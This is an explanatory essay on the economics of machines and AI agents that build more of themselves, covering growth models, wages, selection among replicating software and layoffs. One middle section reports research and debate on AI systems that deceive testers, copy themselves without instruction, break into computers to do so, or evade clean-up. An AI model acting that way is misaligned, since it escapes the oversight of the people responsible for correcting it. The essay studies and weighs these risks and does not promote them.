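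Companies also use households' savings, for example when a pension fund buys their shares. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) studies when automation can pay for its own expansion without workers' savings, a point it calls breakaway. If automated firms want to invest 50 and make profits of 30, they need 20 from somebody else, until their profits reach 50. The paper treats breakaway as separate from whether machines can do the work, so firms could be technically able to replace every worker and still need people's savings.

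### Why GDP still rises

Investment counts as final demand in GDP, so GDP can rise even when consumption is zero. In the first period, the steel and robot economy makes goods worth about $4.24 million and uses up goods worth $2.29 million. The difference of $1.95 million, all of it additional steel and robots, is the economy's GDP if a period is a year. At the same prices, GDP is 85% higher in the next period.

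If people take 20% of output, their share is worth about $850,000. That is 44% of GDP, because GDP excludes the goods used up in production. If people took 70% of GDP, roughly what US consumers spend now, they would be taking about 32% of output, and the economy would still grow by a quarter each period.

GDP is therefore a poor guide to whether people benefit. The economist Philip Trammell argues that once robots can replicate themselves, GDP could explode without an explosion in prosperity, or vice versa.

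### Korinek's symmetric economy

The national accounts treat people and machines differently. If a farmer eats oats, that is consumption, which is part of final demand, but if the farmer's horse eats them, they are an input. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, instead treats people and machines alike as entities that absorb resources, supply services, and grow or shrink in number depending on how much they absorb. He told the Darden School of Business that people absorb food and machines absorb electricity.

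If N is the number of entities of one kind and x is what each absorbs, their number in the next period is

N′ = G(x) × N

where G is above 1 if they absorb more than they need to maintain themselves, and below 1 if they absorb less. What people and machines absorb together must equal what the economy produces from their work and from a fixed resource such as land.

Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) points out that a machine can absorb resources such as electricity without being conscious.

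His simplest case shows what fixed land does. Suppose that people own the land but do no work, that output is the square root of the number of machines, and that each machine needs 0.1 units of output for upkeep:

| Machines | Output | Upkeep | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 64 | 8 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Landowners who wanted to consume as much as possible would stop at 25 machines. A machine-only economy would expand to 100 machines, at which point upkeep would use all its output. It would produce twice as much as the landowners' economy but leave nothing for people to consume.

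Korinek describes the second outcome as a "well-functioning economy where machines produce solely for machines". He calls the idea that demand has to come from people a fallacy. The example supports his view, because every unit of output has a use and the economy can continue indefinitely. But it doesn't show how an economy that people own would get from 25 machines to 100, since each extra machine would leave the landowners with less.

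Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, also divides actual US spending between people and machines. In 2018, consumption, which he calls human absorption, was 68% of GDP, and investment, or machine absorption, was 18%. People and machines shared the 17% that governments spent. (The total is over 100% because the US imports more than it exports.) He thinks 18% is far too low, because most of what machines absorb is counted as inputs rather than investment. But the figure also overstates machine absorption in some ways, since investment includes new houses and most machines still make things for people.

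### Who would invest forever?

According to a comment posted with *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, his work shows that very fast growth is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. The same applies to the models of von Neumann and Korinek, which show what an economy could do if someone or something kept reinvesting all of its output.

In the steel and robot economy, giving up one robot now means having 1.85 robots next period, or 470 after ten periods. Waiting one more period therefore always looks worthwhile to a person who cares about consumption, but that person has no reason to wait forever, because they would never get a robot.

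Economists' usual model of saving avoids this trap by accounting for how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites a survey that asked more than 200 economists how quickly this happens. Using their average answer and assuming very little impatience, a planner would reinvest about three-quarters of income. People would consume the other quarter, which would soon be far more than they consume today. So fast growth could suit human owners very well, but they would be buying a lot.

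Some people want things other than consumption. In the discussion of the car question, a reader suggested that whoever controlled AI might want an arms race, or to remake the world to fit an ideology, and that spending on either has no limit. The sceptic answered that these were special cases, and that it was unclear why normal economic growth would turn into a plan to cover the solar system with statues of a leader. This seems a fair reply to anyone who treats endless investment as the default. But an arms race is less unusual than the statues, because each country may arm only because the others do.

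The investor might also be an AI system. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a future in which AI systems control their own earnings but respect people's property. People and AI would both accumulate capital, and the human share of the economy would shrink towards zero. Suppose the human part starts at 99% of the economy and grows by 2% a year, while the AI part starts at 1% and grows by 40%. The AI part would overtake the human part after about 15 years. People would by then produce a third more than at the start, so they need not be poorer unless they and the AI systems compete for the same resources, such as land.

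### Is this kind of growth a bubble?

*The Autofac Era* argued that any part of an economy that serves only itself is a bubble. In a bubble, people pay more for something than it can ever return to them because they expect to resell it for even more. Growth in the steel and robot economy doesn't depend on that expectation, because its machines turn one robot's worth of inputs into 1.85 robots.

The price of a share in those machines could still be a bubble. If a fund could never stop reinvesting its profits, a shareholder could gain only by selling the share to someone else. Once everyone understood this, the share would be worthless. The machines themselves would still have value to an army that wanted to use them.

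Growth based on investment can also stop abruptly. If the steel and robot makers held output at its present level, they would need only 1,000 of the 1,850 tonnes of steel and 881 of the 1,630 robots. Sales would fall by 46% at once, although no machine had broken. Businesses might stop expanding because of a rumour, or because they had built too much of one thing. Investment in data centres carries the same risk today if companies build them for customers who don't arrive.

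### Energy and land

Von Neumann assumed that natural resources could expand without limit, but they can't. In the example with fixed land, growth ends at 100 machines unless they become more productive. If better technology doubled the output of any given number of machines, the same land could support 400, and growth would stop again there. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* accepts that growth can feed on itself, since new ideas help people find more ideas, but argues that this process still runs into diminishing returns.

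Oil would run short early. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that enough oil remains to build a second economy the size of today's, but not one five times as large. Switching to electricity would let growth continue, but more slowly. The doubling time would be about 1.5 years with solar power and four hours of battery storage at the costs expected for 2030, compared with 1.4 years with nuclear power and 0.9 with fossil fuels. Binder's main estimate assumes a smaller slowdown, to a doubling time of 1.0 years. He also agreed with a reader that four hours of storage is too little for a reliable supply.

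Metals are a smaller obstacle at first. Copper miners now dig ore that is about 0.5% copper, and in an economy ten times as large they might have to use ore that is 0.15% copper. Below about 0.1%, the copper is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical equipment, though the equipment would be somewhat bulkier.

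Power stations also need time to generate as much energy as it took to build them. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calls this the energy payback time. If a solar farm's energy payback time is a year, and all its power goes into building more solar farms, their number can double in about eight months at best.

Even with perfect machines, sunlight limits physical growth on Earth. The planet receives roughly 9,000 times as much power from the sun as people now use, so if energy use doubled every year, it would exceed that supply in about 13 years. GDP might keep rising after that if the economy made better goods with the same energy, but an economy that grew only by making more steel and robots would have to slow down or expand beyond Earth.

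## Would competition favour machines that make more machines?

Competition would favour machines that make extra copies of themselves if buyers couldn't tell them apart from machines that make what people want. Even if nobody chose endless investment, machines that put more of their output into copies would become more common, as bacteria do when they divide faster than their neighbours.

Ely and Szentes (2024) formalise this idea in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. They prove that if buyers have even slightly imperfect information about machines, the only stable outcome is an economy in which people consume nothing. This result depends on assumptions that real markets may not meet.

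### Software that divides the output

The model has two inputs, machines and electricity, and the supply of electricity is fixed. Each machine lasts for one period. Its software turns the first h units of output into new machines and anything left over into consumer goods. Every new machine receives a copy of its maker's software, and occasionally a copying error changes h a little.

People in the model still have a good deal of control. Firms decide how much electricity each machine gets and can unplug it, and the machines have no goals of their own. Consumers own all the firms and all the electricity, so nobody is poor because they lack a job or shares.

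Suppose that H thousand machines produce 9H/(H + 1) thousand units of output. People can consume the most when there are 2,000 machines, which produce 6,000 units. Of these, 2,000 replace the old machines and 4,000 go to people. With 8,000 machines, output rises to 8,000 units, but replacing the machines uses all of it, so nothing is left for people, as in Korinek's example with fixed land.

In the economy that suits people best, h is 1. Each machine makes one replacement and then two units of consumer goods.

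### When buyers know what they are buying

If buyers can identify each machine's software, different machines can have different prices. Suppose an ordinary machine and a unit of consumer goods each cost $1,000, and every machine uses $2,000 of electricity. A firm that buys an ordinary machine and runs it spends $3,000. It earns $3,000 by selling what the machine produces, which is one new ordinary machine and two units of consumer goods. The firm breaks even, as firms do in this model.

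Suppose a copying error creates a variant with an h of 1.05, so that 20 of these machines make 21 new ones. Each also makes 1.95 units of consumer goods instead of 2. If buyers will pay nothing for such machines, a firm that got one free would earn $1,950 from consumer goods but spend $2,000 on electricity. Running the machine would lose the firm $50, so it would leave the machine unplugged and the variant would die out.

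This result depends on the variant's low price. If the variant also sold for $1,000, a firm would earn $3,000 from either machine and have no reason to unplug the variant, even if it knew exactly what the software did. Ely and Szentes prove that some prices keep the economy stable when buyers are fully informed, but other prices that suit firms just as well do not.

### When all machines look the same

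If buyers know nothing about the software, every machine has the same price and gets the same electricity. The variant then makes 1.05 new machines per generation while the original makes 1.00. If they start in equal numbers, the variant outnumbers the original by about 130 to 1 (1.05^100) after 100 generations.

This calculation holds prices fixed, which is reasonable only while the variant is rare. Ely and Szentes don't trace what happens as it spreads, but they show that the economy could settle in a state where every machine puts all its output into copies and receives just enough electricity to make one. Software with a higher h couldn't make more than one copy, and software with an h below 1 would disappear.

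People would still own everything. But machines and electricity would both have a price of zero, because neither would produce anything that people wanted.

### Why better information may not be enough

Ely and Szentes think the realistic case lies in between, where buyers can measure a machine's behaviour only imperfectly. Before buying a machine, buyers see a reading of how many machines its maker produced, with a random error of at most *a* in either direction.

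An ordinary machine makes one copy, so its reading can't be above 1 + a. Suppose that buyers destroy all the copies made by any machine with a higher reading. This is the harshest treatment the model allows. The variant then grows by this factor per generation:

growth = h × G(1 + a − h)

G(x) is the chance that the error is at most x. The first part of the formula is the number of copies, and the second is the chance that their maker's reading looks normal.

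Suppose errors can reach 10% either way, and larger errors are steadily less common until they fade out at 10%. The table shows how variants would do:

| Extra copies per generation | Chance of a suspicious reading | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.919 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.0009 |

Buyers easily stop the variant that makes 5% extra copies and barely stop the one that makes 2%, but the 1% variant spreads. Cutting the extra copies from 1% to 0.1% makes the variant's advantage ten times smaller and its chance of a suspicious reading a hundred times smaller.

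In symbols, if h is 1 + ε, where ε is small, growth in this example is approximately

1 + ε − ε²/(2a²)

The gain from making extra copies is proportional to ε, while the market's penalty is proportional to ε². However small a is, the gain exceeds the penalty when ε is small enough, so some variant can always invade the economy that suits people best.

### How long would it take?

The theorem does not cover how fast the process runs, and better measurement slows it greatly. With errors of up to 10%, the fastest-growing variant gains about 0.5% per generation. If it starts as one machine in a million, it needs about 2,800 generations to become as common as the original. With errors of up to 1%, it needs about 276,000 generations.

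If a generation of robots lasts a year, 2,800 generations would take 2,800 years, which is too long to worry about. Software that copies itself every hour could pass through as many in four months. The model is therefore more worrying for AI agents than for robot factories, although an agent that has to save up for each copy couldn't reproduce every hour.

### Would buyers and regulators be so easy to fool?

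The proof requires measurement errors to become gradually less likely as they get larger, as they did in the table. If every error between −10% and +10% were equally likely and larger errors never occurred, a variant making 1% more copies would have a 5% chance of a suspicious reading. Its growth factor would be 1.01 × 0.95, or about 0.96, so it would die out. Real measurement errors usually do become gradually less likely with size, but the result still depends on how errors are distributed as well as on whether they exist.

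Buyers in the model also see only one reading, from the machine's immediate maker, and know nothing about earlier generations. A manufacturer could keep records for a whole lineage, in which random errors would tend to cancel out. After about 150 generations, the average reading of the 1% variant would be three standard errors above normal, which would be hard to dismiss as chance. The lineage would have only doubled relative to the others by then, so the manufacturer could recall it while it was still rare.

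A regulator could also act on readings that buyers ignore. In the model, buyers trust any reading that an ordinary machine could have produced. Suppose a regulator set a cutoff that 5% of ordinary machines exceed, and scrapped the copies made by any machine above it. It would catch about 8.7% of the makers in the 1% variant, and the variant's extra copies wouldn't make up for the higher losses. Even the 0.1% variant would slowly become less common relative to ordinary machines.

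Such a rule would mean replacing many good machines. Each firm would bear the cost of replacing its own, while everyone would benefit from stopping the variant. This is another externality, and a reason to expect firms to check too little on their own.

### Do machines inherit their makers' faults?

In the model, a machine passes on its own software, including any errors, to the machines it builds. In an ordinary robot factory, the manufacturer installs an approved version of the software on each new robot, even if other robots helped to assemble it. A faulty robot might build too many robots, but they would have normal software.

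Accidental copying errors are also easy to find. An engineer can compare the checksums of the copy and the original, which are short codes that a program calculates from each file. Even a single changed bit would almost certainly produce a different checksum. The engineer can make this comparison without understanding how the software makes decisions.

Deliberate changes to an AI system are harder to check than copying errors. A checksum can show that an update has changed the software, but not whether the new version will behave well. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that it isn't clear whether variation among AI systems would come mainly from copying errors or from designers' deliberate changes. Ely and Szentes mention a similar case, the use of AI to train other AI.

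Some evidence suggests that AI models can inherit traits in this way. In subliminal learning, a "student" language model trains on data produced by a "teacher" model and picks up a trait that the data don't mention. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes 2025 experiments in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. Students trained on those numbers sometimes named cats as their favourite animal.

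Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and in a smaller open model. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves computation by adjusting a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. If so, developers who retrain whole models may have less to worry about.

The student may also acquire traits other than the one the experimenters gave the teacher. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training on the teacher's data often makes related traits more likely too, and that the traits form clusters.

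Someone inspecting the training data could miss an inherited trait, because they would see only numbers. But these experiments show inheritance without selection, since liking cats doesn't cause a model to be copied more.

Dogariu and Pouwelse's simulated servers come closer to the full mechanism, because copies inherited a caution setting that affected how fast their lineage grew. But the simulation had no customers choosing between servers.

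### Wild animals or livestock?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would act on AI systems generally, whether or not they built machines. He used three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- Individuals differ from one another.
- Offspring resemble their parents.
- Some kinds of individual leave more offspring than others.

AI systems seem to meet all three conditions. Companies offer different models, base new ones on old ones, and abandon those that fail. Hendrycks expected competition to make companies and governments hand more decisions to the most effective agents, which he thought would tend to deceive and seek power.

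Boudry and Friederich accept the three conditions but reject the conclusion, because dogs meet the conditions too. Breeders have made most dogs friendly by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. They argue that the outcome depends on whether anyone guides the selection. An animal population is domesticated if people control its reproduction and goes feral if it escapes that control. AI systems are still domesticated, because companies decide which models to develop and release.

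Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since an army could breed AI systems to kill. But Boudry and Friederich see no reason why ordinary market competition should produce selfish AI systems. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers and regulators demand safety.

A machine that makes 1% too many copies may go unnoticed, unlike a plane crash, which passengers hear about. Ely and Szentes assume that firms want to make money from consumer goods, yet the wrong machines still spread in their model because buyers can't see the difference. Boudry and Friederich compare the opacity of modern AI with traditional plant breeding, in which breeders knew nothing about genes and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. They rightly argue that this was still guided selection, but it also shows that well-meaning breeders can miss a harmful trait.

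The two arguments are easier to reconcile if the machines in the model are like house cats. Boudry and Friederich consider cats only partly domesticated, because people feed them but most cats choose their own mates. In the model, firms control the electricity, but each machine's software determines how many copies it makes and what software those copies receive. A manufacturer that installed the software itself would be much more like a dog breeder, who decides which dogs mate.

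A self-replicating economic agent could also be only partly domesticated. Customers would favour lineages that did useful work, but among equally useful lineages, those that spent more of their earnings on copies and paid less to their owners would grow faster. An owner who collected the profits and approved each copy would control which lineages grew, as a breeder does.

### Can breeding itself go wrong?

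Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, think the danger is closer than Boudry does. In *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without that control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but argue that regulators need a measurable way to tell when a system has become able to evolve.

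Müller and his co-authors doubt that breeding will keep AI under control. Farmers selected animals for traits that didn't affect people's ability to control them, but AI developers select for intelligence, which may make deception and escape easier, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, in which Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarises the paper.

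In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any person without becoming harder to control. This is a good argument against the idea that intelligence alone creates a desire for power. It is less reassuring about agents that can rent computers and spend money, because a chess program can only choose chess moves.

Boudry also notes that AI companies retrain models that deceive people, so deception should become less common. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry respond in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that developers of complex systems can only test outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. Retraining works against the deception that testers notice, but any they miss could survive, just as the 1% variant survives when buyers judge machines by noisy readings.

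### If AI systems went feral

Both sides agree that AI systems reproducing without human control would be dangerous. *Reply to Boudry* cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they broke into computers to do so. Evolution would also require changes that pass from copy to copy and affect how many more copies are made.

Evolution works well in software. Boudry describes Tierra, a sealed digital world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Over many generations, parasites, deception and arms races emerged without any human choosing them.

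Trying to remove self-replicating AI systems could leave survivors that are harder to remove, as antibiotics can with bacteria. Suppose there are a million copies, of which 1,000 are good at hiding. A clean-up that removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of those good at hiding would leave about 9,990 ordinary copies and 500 good at hiding. The share that are good at hiding would rise from 0.1% to nearly 5%.

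Boudry expects AI systems to go feral at some point, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. But he thinks the result would be a long contest between attackers and defenders, like the one over computer viruses, which has lasted for decades without a worldwide catastrophe. That record is encouraging, but it may be a poor guide to software that evolves, since, as Boudry and Friederich note, most computer viruses don't mutate.

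## What happens to growth and wages when machines can build machines?

If machines could build more machines without human labour, the economy could grow several times faster than it does now. Workers would probably get a shrinking share of income, but their pay could rise, stay flat or fall. Von Neumann's model can't be used to predict which, because it assumes that workers receive only the necessities of life. Other growth models include both workers and machines and can be used to calculate what each would earn.

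### Why growth normally slows

A bakery with ten bakers gains a lot from its first few ovens, but the fiftieth adds little because nobody has time to use it. The same thing happens to a whole economy when machines pile up beside a fixed workforce. Suppose that output is the square root of machines times workers, and that there are 100 workers. People save 30% of output and turn it into new machines, and 7% of the machines wear out each year:

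| Machines | Output | New machines | Worn out | Growth in machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 30 | 7 | 23% |
| 400 | 200 | 60 | 28 | 8% |
| 900 | 300 | 90 | 63 | 3% |
| 1,837 | 429 | 129 | 129 | 0% |

By the last row, all saving goes to replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops. Rich countries have kept growing because technology keeps making each worker more productive, which has the same effect as a growing workforce. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put that productivity growth at about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

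### The growth formula

Once machines can do all the work, a new machine doesn't need a worker to run it. Twice as many machines produce twice as much, so output per machine stays the same.

Suppose each unit of capital produces A units of output a year. Then K units produce A × K. If people save a share s of this, they add s × A × K of new capital, while a share d of the old capital wears out. Dividing the difference by K gives the growth rate:

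growth = s × A − d

or the saving rate times output per unit of capital, minus depreciation. With a saving rate of 0.30, output of 0.5 per unit and depreciation of 0.07, growth is 0.30 × 0.5 − 0.07, or 8% a year. This matches the second row of the table, except that growth no longer slows as machines accumulate. The economy doubles every nine years. If people save 0.60 instead, it grows by 23% a year and doubles in a little over three.

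A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Binder estimates that the economy could double every year, which would require an A of about 1.07 even if people saved everything.

A could rise too, since firms would have a strong reason to improve their machines once a shortage of workers no longer held them back. If A rose by 5% a year from 0.5, growth would climb from 8% to 23% in about 14 years without any extra saving, unless something else, such as copper or chips, ran short.

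Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would be enough to raise growth dramatically and push labour's share of income towards zero. Automating only research might not be enough, because factories would still need people. Trammell and Korinek saw no sign of this change in data up to 2025, as growth wasn't rising and firms still needed workers and machines together.

### When wages rise and when they fall

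Whether pay rises as the labour share falls depends, in Trammell and Korinek's account, on how well machines replace people, which technologies improve and whether land is scarce:

| Condition | Wages |
|---|---|
| Machines replace people perfectly | Flat, or rising only as workers' own productivity improves |
| Machines replace people well but imperfectly | Rise quickly |
| Better robots draw equipment away from workers | Can fall |
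| Land is scarce, machines replace people perfectly, and only machines improve | Fall towards zero |
| Land is scarce, but machines replace people imperfectly | Rise or fall |

In the first case, workers might produce 60 units of output and machines 40. If the machines' output grows by 8% a year and the workers' output stays the same, the labour share falls from 60% to 13% in 30 years, even though each worker still earns as much as at the start.

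Workers do much better if machines can replace them only imperfectly, because plentiful machines make the remaining human skills more valuable. Suppose output is (√machines + √workers)², with 100 of each. Output is 400, and workers get half of it, or 2 each. With 10,000 machines, output rises to 12,100 and each worker earns 11, five and a half times as much as before, although workers' share of output falls to 9%.

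Wages can fall when workers need equipment but investors can earn more by buying robots instead. A haulage firm can spend its money on a van for a driver or on a robot that needs no driver. As robots improve, the firm buys more robots and fewer vans, and drivers with fewer vans produce less. If a third of the income from the jobs people do goes to the owners of equipment, doubling the robots' efficiency cuts wages by 29%. Wages would avoid falling only if workers' own productivity grew at least half as fast as the robots'.

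Scarce land makes the outcome worse for workers. In the long run, competition among savers holds the income from each machine steady. If a machine then does twice as much work for the same income, the price of that work halves, and so does the pay of anyone who does it by hand. Land and other natural resources receive less than 5% of income today, so the pressure from scarce land would start out weak.

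These are averages. Automation can raise total pay while cutting it for workers who lack the skills to move to better-paid jobs.

### Pay tied to the price of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers an economy in which computers can do every kind of work, directing robots where necessary. Computing is still limited, so using it to replace a person has a cost. Suppose the computing that could do a bookkeeper's job rents for $30,000 a year. A firm would pay a bookkeeper no more than that, but it might well pay that much, because hiring one frees the computing for other work.

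He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or literature, which doesn't. Computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, perhaps with people working alongside them. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, but it pays less than the cost of the computing that could replace it, since otherwise firms would automate it.

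Labour's share of income then falls towards zero because computing keeps growing and the number of people doesn't. If all human work is worth 100 units of computing and the economy has another 100 units, people get half the income. If it has another 9,900, they get 1%.

The world may be some way from even the halfway point. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate of the world's computing capacity. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the lowest figure he uses, 8 billion brains have about 8,000 times that capacity. But the stock of Nvidia's AI chips has doubled about every ten months, according to Trammell and Korinek, and at that pace computers would match the brains' capacity in about 11 years. If a brain performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, it would take about 19 years.

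Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't earn less than before. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so the rest of the economy has to offer them at least as much. This holds only if they can get what they need for production. He accepts that such a zone would have to compete for scarce resources such as land, and the drivers in the haulage example would also have to compete for vans. The argument also covers only total wages, which could hold steady while many people earn less.

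Restrepo also assumes that the computing needed for each job settles at some level above zero. If better software kept reducing that amount, the bookkeeper's $30,000 could keep shrinking.

How suddenly pay changes depends on whether computing power or software limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If only the software is missing, firms automate each task as soon as the software works. An occupation might then keep its high pay until its last task is automated, and lose it suddenly.

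### When automation can pay for itself

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* gives an exact condition for breakaway, the point at which automation can expand without workers' savings. The paper treats AI as "artificial labour", which does tasks as a worker would but which an owner can buy and expand like a machine. Breakaway occurs when

savings from capital income + savings from artificial-labour income ≥ cost of maintaining and extending automation

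Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 40 goes to capital, 30 to artificial labour and 30 to human workers. Owners receive the first two shares, 70 in total, and save half of it, or 35. Maintaining and extending automation costs 40, so the other 5 has to come from workers' savings.

Now suppose firms automate more jobs but do it badly, so that output falls to 98. Capital earns 39, artificial labour 44 and human workers 15. Owners now save 41.5, which covers the cost if it is still 40. Automation can therefore become self-financing while shrinking the economy, because it moves income from workers to owners. This lasts only if owners' savings keep covering the cost as automation advances and the cost changes.

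Whether or not breakaway occurs, more artificial labour lowers people's total income if firms can easily substitute it for human labour, and raises it if they can't. When capital earns 40% of income, the dividing line is an elasticity of substitution of 2.5. At that value, if artificial labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to human labour, firms use 2.5% more of it relative to human labour.

Pay per job can also move differently from total pay. If a job has ten essential tasks, needs a person until machines can do all ten, and tasks are automated at random, about 65% of such jobs survive when machines do 90% of tasks, but only about 10% survive at 99%. The few people still employed could earn as much as before, or more, while total labour income nearly disappeared.

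### RAND's two worlds

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the US research organisation RAND, estimates the difference that self-replicating agents might make. It compares a Tool World, where AI only helps people, with an Agent World, where AI agents can replace any worker or researcher and make more of themselves. Sytsma simulated both worlds 1,000 times from 2025 to 2045, with different assumptions about the technology each time.

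The Tool World grew by an average of 2.0% a year and the Agent World by 5.8%. By 2045 the Agent World's economy was on average about three and a half times as large as the Tool World's, a figure RAND's summary rounds down to three. A few runaway simulations account for much of this gap. At the median growth rates of 2.0% and 4.6%, the Agent World's economy would be only about 1.7 times as large.

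The Tool World came out ahead in 2% of the simulations, because agents were inefficient and there was too little computing to run many of them. The results depended most on how many agents a given amount of computing could support, which Sytsma varied a thousandfold because there is so little evidence about it. The model assumes that agents are safe and displaced workers move smoothly into other activities. It doesn't estimate who would get the extra income.

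### Tasks that machines can't do yet

Wages could stay good for some time, partly because almost every process still needs people somewhere. Suppose a product requires equal amounts of ten tasks, which 100 workers share evenly. If cheap machines take over nine, all 100 workers can move to the last one, as in Binder's case of one task in 20, and output rises tenfold. Workers are then scarce relative to machines, so they receive nearly all the gain. Once machines can also do the tenth task, pay falls to the cost of a machine that does it.

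Trammell and Korinek describe a 2024 study by Korinek and Donghyun Suh that found this pattern of rising and then falling wages in a model fitted to economic data. The economy may still be in the phase when wages rise. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would lower the labour share but raise average wages, though pay in some industries could fall.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Moving tasks from people to machines has therefore contributed a lot to past growth, around half of it according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). But Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of what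 economists call weak links, the tasks that hold back the rest.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy where AI learns from data that work produces, so workers in effect train their replacements. Full automation takes a long time in this model because many tasks stay with people even after machines can do them, as the machines aren't worth using. Even so, when the economy can also accumulate machines, growth becomes explosive while wages stagnate in the long run.

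### Services that people want from people

Human work could also last because customers want a person to do it. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas calls such work the relational sector and includes nursing, teaching, childcare and hospitality. He notes that Starbucks automated much of its coffee-making, decided it had gone too far, and is now hiring more baristas for each café.

If AI makes goods cheap, Imas expects people to spend more on other people's attention. Something similar happened when food became cheap. People could eat only so much of it, so they spent the savings on other things, and the share of American workers employed in farming fell from about 40% in 1900 to less than 2% now. Imas cites an estimate that over 75% of such shifts between industries happen because people want different things as they get richer, and the rest because prices change.

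He also has some experimental evidence that people care who made a thing. Learning that an art print was the only copy raised buyers' valuation of it by 44% if a person had made it and by 21% if AI had. But a preference about art prints is weak evidence that people would spend half their income on human company.

Restrepo is more sceptical and doubts that many people would insist on a human therapist if an AI system as skilled as the world's best therapists were always available. If enough computing can make up for the missing human touch, the cost of that computing still limits what a human therapist can charge.

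Trammell has a different reason to doubt that the sector will be large. In a 2026 interview that he and Imas gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he imagines a Mongolian long ago trying to predict how a rich society would spend its money. That person might have expected people to buy all the yurts and yogurt they wanted and spend the rest on singers. Instead, people invented many new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects the same to happen again, though he says it could go either way. Imas accepts that labour's share may fall but doesn't expect it to reach zero.

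Patel points out that money also leaves the human economy, because people buy machine-made goods but machines don't buy human services in return. Suppose people who sell services spend 60% of their income on one another's services and 40% on machine-made goods. If the machines' owners spend $100 on human services, the recipients spend $60 of it on other people's services, those people spend $36, and so on, for a total income of $250. If the owners spend nothing, that income disappears, however much people value human contact. Human services can therefore support good wages only if people with other income keep buying them.

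### What the models assume about demand

All these growth models assume that everything the economy produces is sold. In the growth formula, whatever people save becomes new machines, so when consumers spend less, investment automatically rises. Restrepo assumes that markets put all labour and computing to their best use, which rules out a slump. Farboodi and colleagues leave out unemployment. Sytsma acknowledges that RAND's model may overestimate output because it assumes "an infinite appetite for investment in AI".

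Imas told Patel that many economic models take demand almost as given and leave out what people want. He added that economists lack the data to say how demand would respond to AI.

The assumption matters most when saving changes quickly. In the earlier example, growth rose from 8% to 23% because people raised their saving from 30% to 60% of income. Their spending on consumer goods would fall from 70% to 40% of income, and shops would lose more than two-fifths of their sales. In the formula, all the extra saving goes into machines. Real firms might respond to the lost sales by cancelling their orders for machines, and models that allow for this can produce a recession where the growth formula predicts a boom.

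## Why might firms automate away their own customers?

Firms might automate away their own customers because each firm keeps all the money it saves on wages but loses only a small part of the spending that those wages paid for. The growth models rule this out, but in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas build a model in which it can happen. They conclude that firms would lay off too many people even if every firm foresaw the danger, and that both workers and owners would lose.

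### The saving and the lost sales

The model has one industry with N identical firms. Each firm has the same number of tasks, and either a person or an AI system can do each one. The firm chooses α, the share of its tasks to automate. The other symbols are:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| w | Wage for one task | 1 |
| c | Cost of having AI do the task | 0.3 |
| s = w − c | Saving from automating it | 0.7 |
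| η | Share of lost wages that laid-off workers replace, through new jobs or benefits | 0.3 |
| λ | Share of their income that workers spend in this industry | 0.5 |
| ℓ = λ(1 − η)w | Sales the industry loses per automated task | 0.35 |
| k | Friction, meaning how quickly automation gets harder | 1 |

In the example, a worker who loses a wage of 1 replaces 0.3 of it, so their income falls by 0.7. They would have spent half of that in the industry, so its sales fall by 0.35. Customers divide their spending equally among the five firms, so the firm that laid off the worker loses 0.07 in sales but saves 0.7.

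Friction is what stops a firm from automating everything. Firms start with the easiest tasks. The first costs almost nothing extra to automate, and each one after it costs a little more, up to k for the last. A firm stops when this extra cost, kα, has used up what remains of the saving after its own lost sales. That gives the equilibrium rate, the share each firm automates when it decides alone:

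equilibrium rate = (s − ℓ/N) / k

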